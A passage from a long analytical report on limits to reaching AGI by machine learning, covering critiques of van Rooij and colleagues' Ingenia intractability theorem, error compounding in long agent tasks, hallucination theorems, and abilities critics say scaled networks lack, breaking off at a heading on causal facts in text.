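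A theorem about learning therefore has to specify which problems it covers. Lecture notes from the University of British Columbia give the standard definition, under which a method learns a class of functions if, for every function in the class, it probably gets an approximately correct answer. It learns efficiently if its running time grows only polynomially with the accuracy and confidence demanded, the amount of data and the size of the function. A larger class is harder to learn because the same method has to work for more functions.

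Sometimes it is impossible to prove or disprove that a class is learnable. In 2019 Shai Ben-David and colleagues studied a learner that sees random points from a line and must choose a finite set of points containing nearly as much of the probability as any finite set could. They proved that a method for this exists if and only if there are finitely many sizes of infinity between that of the whole numbers and that of the points on the line, which the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove. The result requires infinitely many possible points, so it does not apply to a computer, which stores numbers to a limited number of digits.

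Brcic and Yampolskiy also cite a proof that no general procedure can determine whether a learning algorithm will always underfit a given data set, even with unlimited training time.

### The Ingenia theorem

Unlike these results, the claim van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* is specifically about human behaviour. They assume, unlike Lucas and Penrose, that human thought is a form of computation, so a program that behaves like a person is possible in principle. But they argue that nobody can find such a program in feasible time, and conclude that a system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of it.

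They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the behaviour that people might show in them. Her data contain no errors, and she may use any learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

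Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D that can be described in n bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours a person might show in situation s. A program that picks behaviours at random therefore has a success rate of |B_s|/|B|, and A must beat that rate by ε(n). Dr Ingenia's method only has to produce such a program with some probability δ(n).

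Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be tiny, because they only have to be "non-negligible", meaning that for large n they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d. If n is 1,000 and d is 2, 1/n^d is one in a million. If there were two possible behaviours and only one was human, a program that was right 50.0001% of the time would be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues set the standard this low to strengthen their conclusion, since a task that is intractable at this standard is also intractable at any higher one.

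#### How the proof works

The proof starts from another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. A computer can draw samples, each consisting of n bits and a one-bit label, and it knows that one of two things is true. In the perfect case, some efficient program of size at most k always predicts the label. In the chance case, no program of size at most k is right with a probability above

1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and c = 0.5, the advantage over guessing is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. The computer has to work out which case it is in.

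Van Rooij and colleagues rely on a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that this problem is NP-hard, although the cases are so far apart that it looks easy. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, and a fast method for any NP-hard problem would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Hirahara's proof uses random choices, so calling the problem intractable requires assuming that some problems in NP have no fast method, even one that uses random choices and occasionally errs. Most theorists believe this assumption, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

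Suppose now that a fast method M could solve AI-by-Learning. The following procedure would then solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the n bits of each sample as a "situation" and the label as the "behaviour", and set K equal to k.
2. Run M on the samples to get a program A.
3. Measure how often A is right on fresh samples.
4. Repeat this many times and keep the most accurate program.
5. If that program clearly beats chance, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

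In the perfect case, a good program exists, and M finds one often enough that repeated runs are likely to succeed. If each run has a 1% chance, the chance that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. In the chance case, no good program exists. A million fresh samples measure a program's accuracy to within about 0.05 percentage points, so an advantage of one percentage point would be obvious. Smaller values of δ(n) and ε(n) require more runs and samples, but the numbers grow only polynomially. A fast M would therefore give a fast method for an NP-hard problem, which contradicts the assumption, so no such M exists.

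Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They infer that AI-by-Learning may be feasible for trivially simple situations but takes astronomical resources for situations of human complexity. For example, if an input of n bits required 2ⁿ operations, a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about a second for 60 bits, 40,000 years for 100 bits, and more than 10²² years for 160 bits. A hundred bits can encode only about 12 characters of text. Under the assumption, NP-hardness rules out polynomial growth, but it doesn't establish this exact rate.

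They also reject the idea of building a mind one ability at a time. If engineers could feasibly model each ability and combine the results, they could feasibly model the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. On their account, any system that companies build in the near future is a "decoy" that seems human only until someone tests it carefully.

### Does the theorem apply to people?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof fails at the first step of the procedure. That step replaces D, originally the distribution of human behaviour, with whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies, which need not have anything to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour might fail on samples from this new distribution. It then couldn't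 solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so there would be no contradiction.

The proof does work if M has to succeed on every distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time. But then it shows only that no efficient method can learn every function that is easy to compute. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known this, at least in outline, since the 1980s. Cryptography depends on it. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but its output looks random to anyone without the key. Hirahara's hard cases also use a form of encryption, which is why small programs can do no better than guess.

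The theorem shows that for every fast method there is some distribution it cannot learn, but that distribution may differ from one method to another. The conclusion about AGI doesn't follow, because it requires that no fast method people could find can learn one particular distribution, that of human behaviour.

#### Photographs and logic puzzles

Guerzhoy tests the argument by applying it to ImageNet, a collection of photographs that researchers use to train programs to recognise objects. The proof uses no property of human behaviour except that a computer can sample from it, so "behaviour" can be replaced throughout by "the correct label for an ImageNet photograph". The same reasoning would then prove that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet a deep network did it well in 2012. It would also prove that learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below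 the middle of the scale is intractable, when that task is trivial.

A second comparison is the satisfiability problem, or SAT, in which a computer gets a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" and must find values that meet all of them. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and as hard as any problem there. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of values, about 10³⁰. But many instances are easy. For example, if every condition has only two parts, the computer can solve the problem quickly by following chains of rules. The condition "x or y" gives two such rules: if x is false, y must be true, and if y is false, x must be true.

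Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues infer the difficulty of learning human behaviour from the difficulty of learning in general. A proof that a problem is hard in general doesn't show that a particular case of it is hard. For example, SAT is hard in general, but the conditions "x or y", "not x or y" and "not y or z" are easy to solve. If y were false, the first would require x to be true and the second would require it to be false. So y must be true, and the third condition then requires z to be true.

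This also undermines their claim to have found a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. They made Dr Ingenia's task easier by giving her perfect data and a low standard, but harder by requiring her method to succeed on distributions unlike any human behaviour. They did not show that her task is easier overall than the real one.

#### Inductive bias

Human situations and behaviour are highly structured. Guerzhoy mentions natural images, whose parts form hierarchies, and chess moves, which obey the rules. A learning method can exploit such structure if it has a suitable inductive bias. A convolutional network, the kind that first succeeded on ImageNet, detects the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, an ordinary layer of 1,000 neurons has about 150 million weights. A convolutional layer that detects 64 patterns, each three pixels square,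 has 1,728. The convolutional layer can represent far fewer functions, but they include the ones useful for photographs.

Dr Ingenia may use any method, and therefore any inductive bias, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't overlook bias. But the theorem requires the method to work for every distribution, and no bias can help with all of them at once. A suitable bias could still make it feasible to learn human behaviour alone. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody has proved such a bias exists in a form that people could discover, and he thinks people may never find one.

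Children are some evidence that a suitable bias exists, since they learn to behave like the people around them within about twenty years, from far less text than a language model reads. Their bias came from evolution. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that evolution puts an upper limit on how hard general reasoning is to discover, because repeated mutation produced a brain that runs on about ten watts. The limit is very loose because evolution took so long, and people would not be here to ask the question if it had failed. Still, a physical process has produced human-level learning at least once, without a method that works on every distribution.

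#### The record of language models

Language models offer a more direct test, because Dr Ingenia's standard is so low. Suppose a person might plausibly continue a sentence with any of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A token chosen at random would be one of these 1% of the time, while a good language model nearly always chooses one of them. Existing systems therefore meet the theorem's standard for written text, although van Rooij and colleagues hold that they fail it and apply their conclusion to language as well as to the whole mind.

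They point out that careful tests reveal differences between models and people, and that a system's errors cannot be few because it will be wrong in exponentially many situations. Both can be true of a system that easily meets their standard. 1,000 bits can describe about 10³⁰¹ situations. Someone who made a mistake in 1% of them would be wrong in about 10²⁹⁹ situations, which is exponentially many, and would still be right 99% of the time.

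As a defender of the theorem could reply, success at any fixed size does not contradict it, because it describes how the required computation grows as situations become more complicated. For the same reason, the theorem cannot be used to predict failure at any fixed size. The situations an engineer or a nurse meets in a working day are limited in length, and the proof gives no figure for how much computation it would take to learn them.

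Van Rooij and colleagues are partly disputing the claim that AGI is inevitable. They argue that nobody can call success certain without a feasible method that is sure to work. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But the lack of a guaranteed method doesn't make success astronomically unlikely. Engineers routinely solve large SAT instances, for example when they check computer chip designs, although no known method is fast on every instance.

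### The 2026 restatement

In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article for psychologists, van Rooij and Guest repeat the 2024 paper's claim that training AI systems up to human-level cognition is intractable. They write that "sooner will the sun die out than that we will create AGI" through machine learning. Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which announced the article, quotes van Rooij as saying that AI systems can never be trained to reach human-level cognition and "won't even be able to get close". This is a stronger claim than the 2024 paper's, which was about the next few decades.

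In a preprint of the article, van Rooij and Guest treat the theorem as established and do not discuss Guerzhoy's objection. In a footnote, they concede that AI systems may predict or imitate human performance on well-circumscribed tasks, though not across all domains. This concession fits the successes of existing systems better than the word "decoy" does. But we can't tell from the theorem how broad a task must be before it becomes intractable, and a model that can discuss law, medicine and cookery in the same conversation is not doing a narrow task in any ordinary sense.

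Guerzhoy considers one possible defence, which he finds in both the 2024 paper and a post by van Rooij on X. The defence is that the proof uses only distributions from which a computer can sample in polynomial time, not completely arbitrary ones. If human thought is a feasible computation, human behaviour belongs to that class. Guerzhoy replies that the restriction excludes too little, since a program that answers every question with gibberish, or with the output of a cipher, also belongs to the class.

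### What a successful proof would need

A repaired proof would need a mathematical description of human behaviour precise enough for theorems to apply to it, and no such description exists. The proof would also have to define what happens as n grows, because intractability is a property of a family of ever larger problems, while people supply only one set of situations, of limited size. If Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody can describe the mind mathematically, nobody could complete this kind of proof against AGI either.

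The next step would be to show that this particular behaviour is hard to learn. A mathematician could take a problem already known to be hard and show how to turn every instance of it into a question about what people do. The proof might use the fact that people can carry out algorithms. Someone with a pencil can encrypt a message, so human behaviour includes some input–output relationships that no feasible method could learn from examples alone.

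Guerzhoy doubts that this would settle much. People's working memory is small, so they write down intermediate steps when they follow a long algorithm. If the training data include those steps, learning may become easy, as it does for the running results in the example with 100 bits. Without them, the task becomes artificial. No machine can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key of the same length, but people who lack the key can't either. An AGI would need to encrypt a message when given the key and the instructions, which programs already do. The proof would have to concern behaviour that is both hard to learn and important for general intelligence.

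A proof that training can't find human-level behaviour in feasible time would also have to cover the ways developers actually train their systems. Dr Ingenia may process her data however she likes, but in the formal problem she receives only random examples. In 1987 Dana Angluin proved that a learner can efficiently identify any finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states, if it may choose its own test inputs and have its hypotheses corrected. Two years later Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed that learning to predict such machines from random examples alone is as hard as breaking standard ciphers. An agent that runs experiments, or gets the results of tests on its own code, is closer to Angluin's learner, so a proof about random examples doesn't automatically apply to it. Choosing inputs doesn't make everything learnable, though, since well-designed ciphers remain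 hard to learn even then.

The limit on program size is another gap in the proof. Steps 1 and 5 of the procedure work only because M must return a program no larger than k, the size at which a solution is guaranteed to exist in the perfect case. But developers can use a network much larger than the smallest one that would work, and the extra size often makes training easier. Some functions from cryptography are hard to learn even when larger programs are allowed, but these are again ciphers, and the proof would still have to connect them to human behaviour.

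Finally, the proof would have to apply to AGI, which requires performance at least as good as a person's. AI-by-Learning instead requires behaviour that a person might show. A chess program can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a correct answer the same reward whether or not a person would have reached it that way. Even a sound proof that learning to imitate people is infeasible would therefore not rule out training a system that does their work as well as they do.

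## Do accumulating errors and false answers limit reliability?

A model that can do every part of a job may still make occasional mistakes, and a long job gives it many chances to make them. Some critics think these mistakes will always prevent language models from doing long jobs reliably. Others have proved theorems implying that such models must sometimes state falsehoods.

### How errors compound

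The best-known argument about compounding errors is Yann LeCun's. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, supposed that each token a model writes has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong (e = 1%), an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is correct 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that models which write one token after another are "doomed", and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. He said this again at New York University in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

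The algebra is sound, but it depends on three assumptions listed in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026): the error rate is the same at every position, errors at different positions are independent, and errors are never corrected.

The weakest assumption is that a model cannot repair its errors. A commenter in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that a model reasoning in text can write a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it. The chance of being wrong can then fall as the text gets longer. In LeCun's terms, a token is fatal only if no continuation could lead to a correct answer, so few tokens are fatal to a model that can write "that was wrong" and start again, or to an agent that can edit its own files.

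Miranda suggests comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the system is either on track or off track and can move both ways. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off, a 50% chance of getting back. If x is the long-run share of time off track, departures and returns balance when

0.01(1 − x) = 0.5x

which gives x = 2%. The system then finishes on track about 98% of the time, whether the job takes 100 steps or a million. The calculation doesn't show how often real systems recover, which someone has to measure.

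#### Voting

Another way to repair errors is to attempt each step three times and take the majority answer. If the attempts are independent and each is wrong with probability e, the majority is wrong with probability of at most

3e²(1 − e) + e³

For e = 1% this is about 0.03%, so all 100 steps succeed 97% of the time, but this requires three times as much computation.

Taking a majority vote among several attempts fails when the attempts share a cause of error, such as an ambiguous instruction or a false claim learned from the training data. Suppose the model makes the same mistake every time on one step in 1,000. Even if voting removed every other error, a job of 1,000 steps would succeed only 37% of the time. Voting also lowers accuracy when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a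 majority vote of three attempts is right only 35% of the time.

### Failure rates on agent tasks

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to measurements. The research organisation METR had tested AI agents on 170 tasks, mainly in software and research engineering, and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human working time. Its success rate on a task of length t is then

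S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

where T is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. METR calls this the 50% time horizon. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The formula predicts that an 80% success rate requires tasks about a third as long as T, and a 99% success rate requires tasks about one-seventieth as long. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks, which are a quarter as long. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so reliability fell somewhat faster than a constant failure rate predicts.

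The constant-failure-rate formula doesn't fit human performance well. People completed half the tasks that took about an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would mean they completed only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks. (Ord gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) They actually completed more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, which can be written as

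S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant when k = 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. The best-fitting values of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table shows what these values imply for a worker whose half-life is ten hours.

| | Constant rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a 100-hour task | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
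| Longest task at 80% success | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% success | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The last figure is absurd, which suggests that the curve is unreliable so far from the data. METR's own curve fits about equally well but gives a 99% horizon twenty times longer than this one does. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task agents can complete successfully 99% of the time, although much useful work needs at least that level of reliability.

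#### Does the failure rate really fall?

Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success rate against task length cannot show that failures become rarer within a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% chance of failure per minute and the other half carry 10%. Agents then complete 63% of ten-minute tasks, 27% of one-hour tasks and 25% of 70-minute tasks. Someone who read these figures as the history of a single task would conclude that 37% of attempts fail in the first ten minutes, but that only 10% of those that last an hour fail in the next ten minutes. The apparent failure rate falls because nearly all the hard tasks have failed by then, even though the rate within each task is constant.

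Zhao also tested whether a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. The model received a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplied its last result by a number from one list and added a number from the other. Each of 100 problems came in a version with 24 steps and a version that continued to 48, and the model attempted each version eight times. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the problem ended there, but in only 573 when it continued. In a follow-up experiment, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. The drop was larger for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the problem had 96.

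So the error rate e can rise with the length of the whole task, which makes long tasks harder than LeCun's formula implies. But when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct value after step 24 and presented the remaining steps as a new problem, the model's error rate fell back to its level on short problems.

### Long tasks made of simple steps

LeCun's formula also has an optimistic side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the number of steps H that a model can complete with probability s, if it gets each step right with probability p:

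H = ln s / ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If its accuracy per step rises to 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. An improvement that hardly shows in a test of short questions can therefore let a model do tasks ten times as long.

To measure how well models carry out a known plan, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the researchers named a word and the model had to add its number to a running total. Qwen3-32B, answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts at the task. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

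Part of the reason was that errors led to more errors. When the researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, it made more mistakes on later turns, and larger models were no less prone to this. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were not affected, and their accuracy on the hundredth turn stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also lengthened the tasks that models could do in a single answer. At 80% accuracy, OpenAI's GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet added up 432. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one error in 10,000 steps.

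In many systems, the success rate still falls roughly geometrically as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 agent runs and found that a formula like LeCun's fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the others, strong models stayed almost perfect up to a certain task length and then failed abruptly. The type of task mattered nearly as much as the model.

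#### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that kept errors from compounding by correcting them at every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. The system used a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no special reasoning training, for each move. Each copy received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position.

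For each move, the system collected answers until one led every other by k votes. If a copy is right with probability p and all wrong copies agree with one another, the vote picks the right answer with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each copy errs once in 1,000 moves, the chance of a perfect solution is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁶ with one vote per move, 35% if the chosen move must lead by two votes, and 99.9% if it must lead by three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total computation grows slightly faster than the length of the task. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made no errors.

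Some errors were correlated. Unusually long or badly formatted answers were more often wrong, and some moves produced several of them, so the system discarded these answers and generated new ones. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The result shows that a long series of steps can succeed even when each step has some chance of error. But the researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into tiny steps whose answers a program could compare exactly. A few lines of ordinary code also solve the puzzle. In most jobs, deciding on the steps is a large part of the work, and two good paragraphs of a report will not match word for word. Voting on larger pieces of work is much less effective. If a copy had to make 1,000 moves before each vote, with a 1% error rate per move, only about one attempt in 23,000 would be correct, and the system would need several correct attempts.

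### Must a model sometimes state falsehoods?

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement, such as an invented date of birth. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every computable language model hallucinates, whatever its design or training.

They number all the models h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and all possible questions s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. They then define the true answer to each question as something other than what the model with the same number gives:

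f(sᵢ) ≠ hᵢ(sᵢ)

Every model is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the true answer to sᵢ must differ from the answers of all models h₀ through hᵢ, then each model hⱼ is wrong about sⱼ and every later question, and so about infinitely many.

The weakness of the proof is that it defines the truth to contradict the models. Applied to one model at successive stages of training, it produces a world in which every conclusion the model draws beyond its training examples is false. If the model works out that 7 + 5 = 12 without having seen that sum, the answer in that world is not 12. Real facts don't depend on a model's output, and many follow patterns that a model can learn. The Ingenia theorem of van Rooij and colleagues has a similar gap, since it shows that every learner fails on some problem, but not that it fails on the problem people care about.

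Xu and colleagues also assume that each question has exactly one correct answer, and they count a model as hallucinating if it misses even one of infinitely many questions, a standard no person could meet. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts the theorem but disputes its practical importance. A model can be wrong about infinitely many questions but rarely be wrong in use, if most of those questions are longer than any book and nobody will ask them.

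#### Facts that appear only once

A more realistic theorem comes from researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, study base models, which have learned to predict text but had no further training. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true and half are random errors, and count a statement as "true" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

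err ≥ 2 err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own statements that are false, err_test is its error rate on the test, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70% of those days.

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has never read a person's birthday can only guess it. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V|/|E|, the ratio of valid answers to errors, is small. Kalai and colleagues show that the share of false answers is then at least roughly the share of birthdays that appear exactly once in the training data. If that share is 20%, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Turing, whose estimate implies that when many facts appear only once in a sample, many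 others probably don't appear in it at all. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already given a similar bound, but its analysis didn't include questions or the option of declining to answer.

The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it requires facts that follow no pattern and a well-calibrated model. Text prediction tends to produce calibration, because a model that could lower its loss by rescaling its probabilities would learn to do so. Later training often changes the calibration, and Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

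#### Answering "I don't know"

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" gives a simple counterexample to the idea that every system must hallucinate. A program with a question-and-answer database and a calculator can answer what it has stored or can calculate, and otherwise reply "I don't know", so it never states a falsehood. The paper's lower bound on errors does not rule this out because the program is badly calibrated in the technical sense. It declines to answer far more often than the text it learned from does.

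Xu and colleagues' theorem still applies to such a program, because their definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination wherever the correct answer is something else. But that response doesn't mislead anyone. Saying "I don't know" also helps with problems that no computer can solve in general. A model asked whether a piece of code will ever stop can run it for an hour, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise say that it doesn't know.

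A model that always declines to answer is useless, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have also discouraged declining by how they score models. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined mark answers right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, with one point for a correct answer and a deduction of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong one. At t = 90%, the deduction is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then lose a point on average by answering, since 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, while one that is 95% sure would gain half a point.

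### Five limits in one theory

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that scaling cannot remove five problems: models hallucinate, make poor use of long inputs, reason less well on unfamiliar material, rely on search results that may be irrelevant, and connect images and text imperfectly. It attributes all five to the mathematics of computation, information and learning.

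The five are supported by very different kinds of evidence. The theorems about hallucination repeat the argument of Xu and colleagues, with the same weakness. The printed proof that every model errs infinitely often also has a mistake. It assigns question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), which is just k, so it guarantees only one error per model. Xu and colleagues' construction does prove the claim. Another theorem states that learning m unrelated yes-or-no facts to within an error of ε takes at least on the order of m/ε² examples. That is too high if the examples are correct, because a model that has memorised each fact once makes no errors.

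The paper attributes the other four problems to causes that include too little training on distant positions in a text and images having less influence on training than words. Those are good reasons to expect trouble from particular designs, but developers can change the designs and the training data. The paper itself recommends changes such as using different forms of attention and gradually lengthening the training texts. If these changes work, the limits apply to present models rather than to scaling in general.

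## Which abilities do critics say scaled networks lack?

A system that rarely made mistakes could still lack an ability that AGI requires. Critics of scaling most often cite five such abilities: learning from little data, learning after training has ended, understanding cause and effect, coping with situations unlike the training data, and forming new concepts.

### Learning from little data

People learn many skills from much less experience than networks need. A teenager can learn to drive with about 50 hours of supervised practice, or perhaps 1,500 miles. The AI model in Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation, according to Transformer. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024), a critique of neural networks as a basis for AGI, estimates that a person would need 44,750 years to play the 196 million practice games used to train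 the Go program AlphaGo Zero. The gap is also wide for language. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for twenty years would take in about 220 million words, while K2-Horizon's pre-training text was more than 50,000 times as long.

François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, made this gap central to his definition of intelligence. In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. For tasks that a system learns to a given standard, his formula is roughly

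intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Priors are what the system already knew about the task, and experience is the information it received while learning. Generalisation difficulty measures how far the final test differs from what the system practised. Doubling the practice data may make a system more skilful, but it also increases the denominator, so the system may be no more intelligent by this measure. Chollet therefore objects that scaling can increase skill without improving the ability to learn.

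This report defines AGI by what a system can do, so inefficient training doesn't matter if the finished model can pick up new tasks quickly. Language models can learn from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show that this can work in unfamiliar environments.

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist whom Transformer interviewed, doubts that people are better learners than neural networks in general. People may just be better at learning what matters in the human world, because evolution gave them useful biases about subjects such as faces and social life. Those biases would help little with predicting how a protein folds. Inefficient learning is a bigger obstacle where data are scarce. For example, household robots need first-person video of chores, and start-ups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry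 with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

### Learning after training

Continual learning is the ability to learn from new experience without losing earlier abilities. Sutton and Cao both consider present models incomplete because the weights normally stay fixed once a model is in use. Simply resuming training can damage what a network has already learned.

A network with two weights shows why learning a new task can make a network worse at an old one. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it has learned to answer 1 when the input is (1, 0), with the weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. It is then trained only on a new task, to answer 3 when the input is (1, 1). Both weights affect the new answer equally, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and stops at w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 1. The new answer is now right, but the old one has changed from 1 to 2. The weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2 would have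 solved both tasks, and gradient descent finds them if the training data include both examples.

Forgetting is therefore not inevitable, but rehearsing old material takes computation, and a model trained on trillions of tokens has a lot to rehearse. Sublime goes further and argues that any change to a network's architecture or inputs requires retraining it from scratch, but developers' practice in 2026 contradicts this. The K2 Team greatly extended how much text its trained model could take in, and later merged five separately trained copies, without starting again.

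Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and give the model written notes. Notes work well for facts and instructions, and keeping its earlier reasoning helped GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But an agent that handled a million tokens a day would fill K2-Horizon's 512,000-token limit in half a day, and would then have to choose what to summarise or look up later. Having notes about a skill is also different from having the skill, just as reading a book about swimming is different from being able to swim. The successes of existing models are weaker evidence against this alleged gap than against the others, since most of those successes came from models with frozen weights.

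### Cause and effect

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, sorts questions about causes into three levels.

| Level | Activity | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Seeing | Do people who take aspirin have fewer headaches? |
| 2. Intervention | Doing | If I take aspirin, will my headache go away? |
| 3. Counterfactual | Imagining | Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache? |

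The answers can point in opposite directions. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) describe an imaginary drug. Patients who take it have a survival rate 43 percentage points higher than other patients. Yet if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug looks good in the records because doctors give it mainly to the minority of patients it helps. A third-level question is how many of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, and the answer is only about 2%.

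In that example the records are misleading, but someone who also knew how the doctors chose their patients might correct for this. A simpler case shows that data alone can't always reveal what causes what. Suppose two lamps are always either both on or both off, each half the time. Lamp A's switch might control lamp B, or B's might control A. Both arrangements produce the same record, however long anyone watches. But if someone turns A on by hand, B always comes on in the first arrangement and is on only half the time in the second.

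Bareinboim and colleagues prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that for almost all systems of causes, observations do not settle every question about interventions, and experiments do not settle every counterfactual question. "Almost all" means that if a system's probabilities were drawn at random, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. More data of the same kind, or more computing power, would not settle the remaining questions.

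Experiments can leave counterfactuals open in a similar way. Suppose half the patients given a drug in a trial recover, and so do half of those not given it. The drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and prevent everyone else from recovering. The trial's results are the same in both cases.

#### Causal facts in text

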